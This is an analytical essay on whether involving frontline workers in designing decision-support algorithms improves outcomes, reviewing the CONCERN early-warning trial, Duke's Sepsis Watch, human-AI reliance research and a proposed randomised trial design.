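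The model uses what nurses do as well as what they write. A supplement to the trial report, *Real-time surveillance system for patient deterioration* (Rossetti, 2024), gives the example of a nurse who takes a patient's vital signs every two hours when the ward requires it only every six. Another nurse might withhold a scheduled dose of metoprolol, which slows the heart, because the patient's pulse is about 60 instead of the usual 90. The model's inputs include the content and frequency of nurses' notes, the frequency of vital-sign checks and of comments on them, decisions about medication, and whether a nurse did something at an unusual time. Every hour, the model processes the past 24 hours of records and rates the patient's risk of deteriorating in the next 24 hours as green, yellow or red.

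Nurses and doctors helped shape the CONCERN display in three stages, according to the trial's protocol, *The Communicating Narrative Concerns Entered by Registered Nurses (CONCERN) Clinical Decision Support*, by Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues. In design sessions, clinicians explained which features of their existing tools they found useful. Focus groups then discussed mock-ups and early results, and finally clinicians tried a working prototype in simulations. Columbia University's *CONCERN Early Warning System (EWS)* reports that 17 nurses took part in six of these sessions.

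The finished display is a coloured icon in the patient list that every nurse and doctor sees on logging in. It doesn't interrupt their work. Double-clicking it shows the reasons for the score and the score's trend over up to 72 hours. To avoid wearing staff out with warnings, the developers planned for only 2 to 3 per cent of patients to be marked red and 20 to 25 per cent yellow.

Clinicians' influence on the model itself is less clear. According to the protocol, the developers chose logistic regression, a fairly simple method, partly because the focus groups wanted an explainable model. The trial report, however, describes boosted decision trees, which combine many small models and are harder to explain.

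### The CONCERN trial

Rossetti, Dykes and colleagues (2024), in *Multisite Pragmatic Cluster-Randomized Controlled Trial of the CONCERN Early Warning System*, tested the system in four hospitals belonging to two health systems in the north-eastern United States. *Nature Medicine* published the trial in April 2025. A computer randomly assigned 37 wards and intensive care units to CONCERN and 37 to usual care, separately within each health system. Randomising whole units meant that colleagues on the same ward worked in the same way. Each health system took part for a year, one from October 2020 and the other from October 2021.

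The analysis covers 60,893 hospital stays by adults, 33,024 of them in the CONCERN group. It excludes patients in palliative care and those with do-not-resuscitate orders. In the table, a ratio below 1 means the outcome was less frequent, or the stay shorter, with CONCERN. The ratios are adjusted for age, sex, race, ethnicity, other illnesses and health system. If the 95% confidence interval includes 1, the result is compatible with no difference.

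| Outcome | CONCERN | Usual care | Adjusted ratio (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 181 | 265 | 0.644 (0.532–0.778) |
| Average stay | 6.6 days | 7.2 days | 0.914 (0.902–0.926) |
| Sepsis | 1,461 | 1,578 | 0.925 (0.861–0.993) |
| Unplanned transfer to intensive care | 505 | 377 | 1.249 (1.093–1.426) |
| Cardiopulmonary arrest | 123 | 128 | 0.843 (0.658–1.080) |
| Readmission within 30 days | 2,544 | 2,234 | 0.986 (0.929–1.047) |

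At any point in their stay, patients in the CONCERN group had a risk of dying about 36 per cent lower than the other patients. NEJM Journal Watch reports mortality of 0.55 per cent in the CONCERN group and 0.95 per cent in the other group, a difference of one death for every 250 patients. The evidence on sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is weaker because the confidence interval almost reaches 1, which would mean no difference between the groups. Rossetti and colleagues report that stays were 11.2 per cent shorter, but their ratio of 0.914 implies 8.6 per cent.

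The increase in transfers to intensive care may be how the system helped, if doctors moved patients while treatment could still work. It also adds to the demand for intensive care, and Liu, who summarised the trial for other clinicians, advises hospitals to expand their capacity before they adopt such a system.

The mortality figure is harder to interpret because the analysis followed each patient only until the first recorded event. If a patient developed sepsis or had an unplanned transfer to intensive care and later died, the analysis counted only the sepsis or the transfer, not the death. CONCERN units transferred more patients, which could have removed some deaths from their count.

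This is unlikely to explain the whole result. At the usual-care rates, the CONCERN group would have had about 314 deaths and 447 transfers. It had 133 fewer deaths and 58 more transfers, so even if all 58 additional transfer patients had died, more than half of the difference in deaths would remain. Usual-care patients also developed sepsis more often, which probably removed more deaths from the usual-care count. In a later analysis of 1,013 stays with unplanned transfers, listed by Columbia University, mortality was lower among patients from CONCERN units. But CONCERN influenced who was transferred, so these two groups of patients may have differed despite randomisation.

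The trial has other weaknesses. Patients in the usual-care group had slightly more long-term illness, though the researchers adjusted for this. Many patients moved between units, so the researchers analysed individual stays instead of comparing wards as they had planned. The team that developed the system also ran the trial. Even so, the trial provides unusually strong evidence that care teams did better with the system than without it.

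### Why usual care is the wrong comparison for participation

CONCERN units received a package of the model, the display, training sessions, posters, pocket cards and local champions who promoted its use, while usual-care units received none of it. The difference in deaths is therefore the effect of the whole package, and the trial cannot show how much each part contributed.

Nurses' knowledge also entered the system in two ways. The model learned from records that nurses had made for other purposes, which the developers could have used without speaking to any nurses. Nurses also contributed through the design sessions. To measure what the sessions added, the hospitals would have needed a third group of units with the same model and training but a display that the developers had designed on their own.

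Interviews suggest what participation might have contributed. In *Factors Influencing Clinician Trust in Predictive Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Schwartz, George and colleagues, 2022), eight nurses and nine doctors or physician assistants described their experience of using CONCERN for one to six months. Some had attended the design focus groups and found them useful as training. Others who had missed the training understood the score poorly, and a few were frustrated about it. Several wanted to know that clinicians had helped to develop the system. However, the interviewer belonged to the CONCERN team, which may have discouraged criticism.

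Some nurses said they had changed what they recorded, or would do so, to make the score match their own view of the patient. One worried that she was putting her concerns in the wrong boxes. If many nurses adjust their notes this way, the notes will differ from those used to train the model, which nobody had written to influence a score. The developers had foreseen that recording habits might change and had planned to update the model every three months, but they kept the same version throughout after an interim check found no need for an update.

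Researchers have since tested the method on data from 208 American hospitals and found that it still predicted deterioration outside the places where it was built. A further study in five health systems, funded until January 2027, will examine fairness and the conditions for successful use. That study is observational and has no comparison system designed without clinicians, so it will not isolate the effect of participation either.

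### Sepsis Watch

Duke University Hospital developed Sepsis Watch with the staff who would use it. A deep-learning model estimates each emergency patient's risk of sepsis from measurements, test results and medical history. A team of clinicians, administrators and data scientists designed the workflow while others built the model, according to *Integrating a Machine Learning System Into Clinical Workflows*. A rapid-response nurse sees the warnings and phones the emergency doctor. They then dismiss the alert, put the patient on a watch list or start treatment, according to Duke Health's *Duke's Augmented Intelligence System Helps Prevent Sepsis in the ED*.

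Frontline staff kept their influence after the system went live in November 2018. DIHI's *Sepsis Watch™*, an account by the Duke institute that ran the project, reports that nurses and emergency doctors sat on the committee that steered the six-month pilot. They led changes to the application, and the developers released a revised version in February 2019. During the pilot, the hospital completed the recommended three-hour treatment about twice as often as it had on average in the previous two years.

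The figures for deaths are less reliable. HIMSS's *Squeaky Clean Data Strategy That Prevents Sepsis*, a promotional case study from 2023, reports that sepsis mortality at Duke's three hospitals fell from 8 to 5.5 per cent. HIMSS, a health-technology association, gives its own framework for digital hospitals part of the credit for the fall. There was no control group, and the trial registry entry reproduced in Veeva's *Implementation and Evaluations of Sepsis Watch* likewise lists 32,003 patients in a single group.

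A fall of this size can occur even if no one is saved. Suppose a hospital diagnoses 100 cases of sepsis and eight patients die. If a new system leads it to diagnose another 45 milder cases, and all of those patients survive, mortality falls from 8 per cent to 5.5 per cent (8 in 145). There is no sign that this happened at Duke, but comparing only the rates before and after cannot rule it out.

A more recent study, *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation* (Valan, Prakash and colleagues, 2025), tested whether the model could detect sepsis in emergency patients at Summa Health, another organisation with a community setting. It did not examine whether patients there would live longer if staff used the model.

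Sepsis alerts have also been followed by improvements elsewhere. *Sepsis Alert Systems, Mortality, and Adherence in Emergency Departments* (Kim, Ko and colleagues, 2024) combined 22 studies with 19,580 patients and found that alerts were associated with lower mortality and faster treatment. *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care* reports that the sepsis death rate in two San Diego emergency departments fell by 1.9 percentage points after they introduced a deep-learning alert. Nurses there reported passing the warning to a doctor in about 55 per cent of cases, and those patients received antibiotics sooner. Duke's results could therefore come from the alert itself, a nurse's follow-up, or the staff's part in the design.

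### Trust and appropriate reliance

Many evaluations ask workers whether they trust a system. Trust is an attitude, while reliance is what workers do with the system's output. Reliance is appropriate when workers accept correct output and reject incorrect output. Workers can come to trust a system more without relying on it more appropriately.

Suppose the benefit software makes 100 recommendations, 80 right and 20 wrong. A caseworker accepts 76 of the right ones and 15 of the wrong ones. She rejects the other five wrong ones and decides those cases correctly, but she also rejects the other four right ones and gets those cases wrong. She makes 76 + 5 = 81 correct decisions, only one more than if she had accepted every recommendation.

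| Caseworker | Right ones accepted (of 80) | Wrong ones rejected and corrected (of 20) | Share of all recommendations accepted | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The one described | 76 | 5 | 91% | 81 |
| One who trusts the software more | 79 | 1 | 98% | 80 |
| One who is better at spotting errors | 76 | 15 | 81% | 91 |

A manager who measures success by how often caseworkers accept the software's recommendations would prefer the second caseworker, who adds nothing to the software's accuracy. The third caseworker makes the best decisions but accepts the fewest recommendations.

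A worker adds accuracy only if she corrects more errors than she introduces. If the software is right in a share *a* of cases, she accepts a share *s* of its right answers, rejects a share *d* of its wrong ones and then decides a share *k* of those correctly, her gain over the software is

(1 − *a*) × *d* × *k* − *a* × (1 − *s*)

For the caseworker described, this is 0.2 × 0.25 × 1 − 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.01. If she corrected only four of the five wrong recommendations she rejected, the gain would disappear. The formula also shows why oversight gets harder as software improves. If the software were right in 95 per cent of cases and she behaved the same way, she would correct 1.25 errors in every 100 cases and introduce 4.75.

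The clinicians in Schwartz and colleagues' study judged CONCERN mainly by whether it agreed with their own impression of the patient, and trusted it more when it did. But a score that always agrees with the nurse gives her no new information. It is most useful when it is right and she is wrong, which is also when she is inclined to trust it less. Some clinicians handled this well by treating an unexpected yellow or red score as a reason to look at the patient again, while still making the decision themselves.

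### Whether people and AI do better together

If a caseworker at a benefit office is right in 81 per cent of cases when she uses the software, it has helped her only if she is less accurate without it. The software has helped a great deal if she is right in 70 per cent of cases by herself, but it has made her worse if she is right in 85 per cent.

In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 106 experiments, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) found that people with AI did better than people alone, by 0.64 standard deviations on average. But they did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95 per cent interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses occurred mainly in decision tasks, while creative tasks showed gains. The combination tended to do better than either alone when people outperformed the AI, but adding a person tended to reduce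 performance when the AI was better.

These experiments appeared between 2020 and mid-2023, so they involve older systems and leave out most work with current language models. Their pattern is still concerning because, as AI becomes more accurate, more tasks will fall into the group where people made the result worse. Most were also short, and their participants had rarely helped design the system or learned over months where it fails. An average across them is therefore weak evidence about a team like the Danish caseworkers, who know things about a client that are not in the file.

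Later research examines why human-AI combinations disappoint. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (Almog, 2025) cites studies of hiring, radiology and pretrial courts which suggest that professionals often underuse good recommendations. Overconfidence is one common explanation. The paper also cites a 2025 experiment by Caplin and colleagues, in which how much people benefited from AI depended largely on how well they judged their own accuracy. For example, a caseworker who knows which kinds of files she gets wrong can accept help with those and rely on her own judgment for the rest.

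Almog tested another explanation, that people worry about how relying on AI makes them look. In July 2025, Almog hired 450 American freelancers on Upwork to sort images for $10. They gave an answer, saw an AI recommendation and could then change their answer. About 30 per cent would be invited back at double the pay on a human-resources specialist's advice. The specialist saw how accurate each worker had been and, for some workers, also how often they had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew that the specialist was supposed to judge only how accurate they would be in the same task with the same AI.

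| | Reliance hidden | Reliance visible |
|---|---|---|
| Answers changed to match the AI | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Final accuracy | 79.1% | 76.4% |

The workers whose reliance on the AI was visible thought for about two seconds longer before their first answer, but those answers were no more accurate. They followed the AI less and made more mistakes, and they were no better at choosing when to follow it. Telling them that the specialist knew about their good record on the platform made no difference.

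The workers feared that switching to the AI's answer would suggest a lack of confidence in their own judgement, and this fear was justified. When Almog rehired some of them to rate other workers, they penalised three extra switches slightly more than one wrong answer, even though their own pay depended on the accuracy of the person they were matched with.

The result matters for any office that logs overrides, although sorting images for a stranger is very different from deciding someone's benefits. Freelancers competing for a second job may also care more about appearances than permanent staff do. If managers can see how often each caseworker accepts a recommendation, some caseworkers will reject good advice to look independent. Where staff have to justify every disagreement, as in the recruiting team whose director spoke to Lee and colleagues, they are under pressure to accept recommendations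 instead. In both cases, the log influences the behaviour it records. The rule that managers may not use such logs for appraisal therefore protects the quality of decisions as well as the staff.

### Having a say over an algorithm

Some experiments come closer to participation by giving people some control. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2018), in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, asked people to predict students' test results and paid them for accuracy. Participants could use their own forecasts or those of a statistical model they knew was imperfect. About a third chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. When they could adjust each forecast by up to ten points, about three quarters chose it. Choosing the model more often also improved their predictions, because it was more accurate than they were.

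In a second experiment, people were almost as willing to use a forecasting model they could adjust by two points as one they could adjust by ten. People who could adjust the forecasts were also more satisfied with the process and thought more highly of the model than people who could not.

The experiments show that giving workers a little control over an algorithm increases their use of it, but more use improves results only if the algorithm is good enough to rely on. A token adjustment may be enough to get workers to use a forecasting model that is better than they are. But a two-point adjustment would not help a caseworker whose software has misread sick leave. Over time, workers may also start to suspect that their control is too small to matter, as the tutors did with their reviews of the statistics assistant.

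In online experiments, Lingwei Cheng and Alexandra Chouldechova (2023) compared letting people adjust a model's forecasts with letting them influence how the model was made, by choosing either the type of algorithm or the information it used. Choosing the algorithm made people more willing to use the model, but choosing the information did not. Giving people control over both the forecasts and the model's design worked no better than giving them control over one. The researchers reproduced only part of the earlier findings on adjusting forecasts.

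This experiment is probably the closest to a controlled comparison of participatory and ordinary design, but its conditions were very different from those of a workplace. Participants spent a few minutes choosing from a list. They had no special knowledge of the cases, no colleagues to argue with and no chance to say that the model was predicting the wrong thing. The experiment mainly measured whether people would use the model, so it cannot show whether frontline workers would have produced a better one.

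Surveys cover real workplaces but lack the control of an experiment. *The impact of AI on the workplace* (Lane, Williams and Broecke, 2023) reports the OECD's early 2022 surveys of 5,334 workers and 2,053 employers in finance and manufacturing in seven countries. Workers who said their employer consulted staff or their representatives about new technology were more likely to report that AI had improved their performance and working conditions.

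Consultation may have caused these better results, but it is just as possible that well-run firms both consult their staff and introduce technology competently, or that contented workers are more likely to remember being consulted. The answers are also workers' impressions of their own performance, not counts of correct decisions. The OECD's later experiment at three German manufacturers compared designs, but only in a simulation.

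### A trial that would settle the matter

There appears to be no published trial that gives comparable workers a participatory and an ordinary version of the same system and then measures their decisions. Such a trial would be possible. For the benefit software, it could divide offices by lot into four groups:

| Offices | Which system they receive | Did their own staff help to design it? |
|---|---|---|
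| Design partners | Participatory version | Yes |
| Recipients | The same participatory version | No, staff elsewhere did |
| Ordinary | A version by developers and managers, with normal user testing | No |
| Unchanged | None | No |

Comparing the recipients with the ordinary offices would show whether participation produces a better system. Comparing the design partners with the recipients would show whether people use a system better because they helped to make it. Comparing either version with the unchanged offices would show whether it improves on current practice, the question the CONCERN trial answered.

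Both versions would need the same data, underlying model, budget and deadline. If the participatory team received an extra six months, the trial would partly measure the effect of the additional time. If that team spent part of its budget on caseworkers' time, the other team could spend the same amount on additional testing. Participating caseworkers would also need real authority over what the software predicts, which cases it excludes and how it displays its advice, because a trial that limited them to cosmetic choices would be a poor test of participation.

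The number of cases is the first practical obstacle. Suppose caseworkers with the ordinary version decide 81 per cent of cases correctly, and the trial should be able to detect a rise to 84 per cent. With the usual conventions, a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of finding a real effect, each group needs

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.81 × 0.19 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 0.03² ≈ 2,500 cases

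If each office provides 100 cases and cases from the same office have a correlation of 0.02, correcting for clustering multiplies the required number of cases by 1 + 99 × 0.02, or about 3. Each group therefore needs about 75 offices.

Differences in skill between design teams are a more serious obstacle. If one participatory team beats one ordinary team, it may only have had a better programmer, and testing their systems in more offices would not reveal this. Suppose the accuracy of different teams' systems has a standard deviation of three points under either method. To detect a three-point advantage for one method, the trial would need about 2 × 2.8² ≈ 16 teams per method, even if it measured every system's accuracy perfectly.

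Using thirty-two teams would once have made the trial extremely expensive. With language models, a team can produce a working version largely by writing instructions and test cases, which may take weeks instead of years. A first trial could also be made smaller by having caseworkers from many offices use the competing versions on the same old files, some with planted errors. This would measure decision quality without risking real applicants' payments, but it wouldn't reproduce the interruptions and backlogs of a normal week.

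Reviewers who don't know which version a caseworker used should judge the decisions. The trial should report separately how many correct recommendations caseworkers accepted and how many wrong ones they caught, because a single accuracy figure could hide a change in how much they rely on the system. It should also count exceptions, repair work and workload, and measure trust in a separate survey that managers cannot see. Repeating the measurements after a year would show whether any advantage lasts after memories of the workshops fade.

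The results should also include the hours that workers spend on design. If participation takes 600 hours of staff time and raises accuracy by three points in an office that decides 10,000 cases a year, it prevents 300 wrong decisions annually. When the office set its referral threshold, it counted each wrong decision as 400 minutes lost. At that rate, the higher accuracy saves 2,000 hours a year and makes up for the time spent in workshops in under four months. With a gain of half a point, this would take almost two years.
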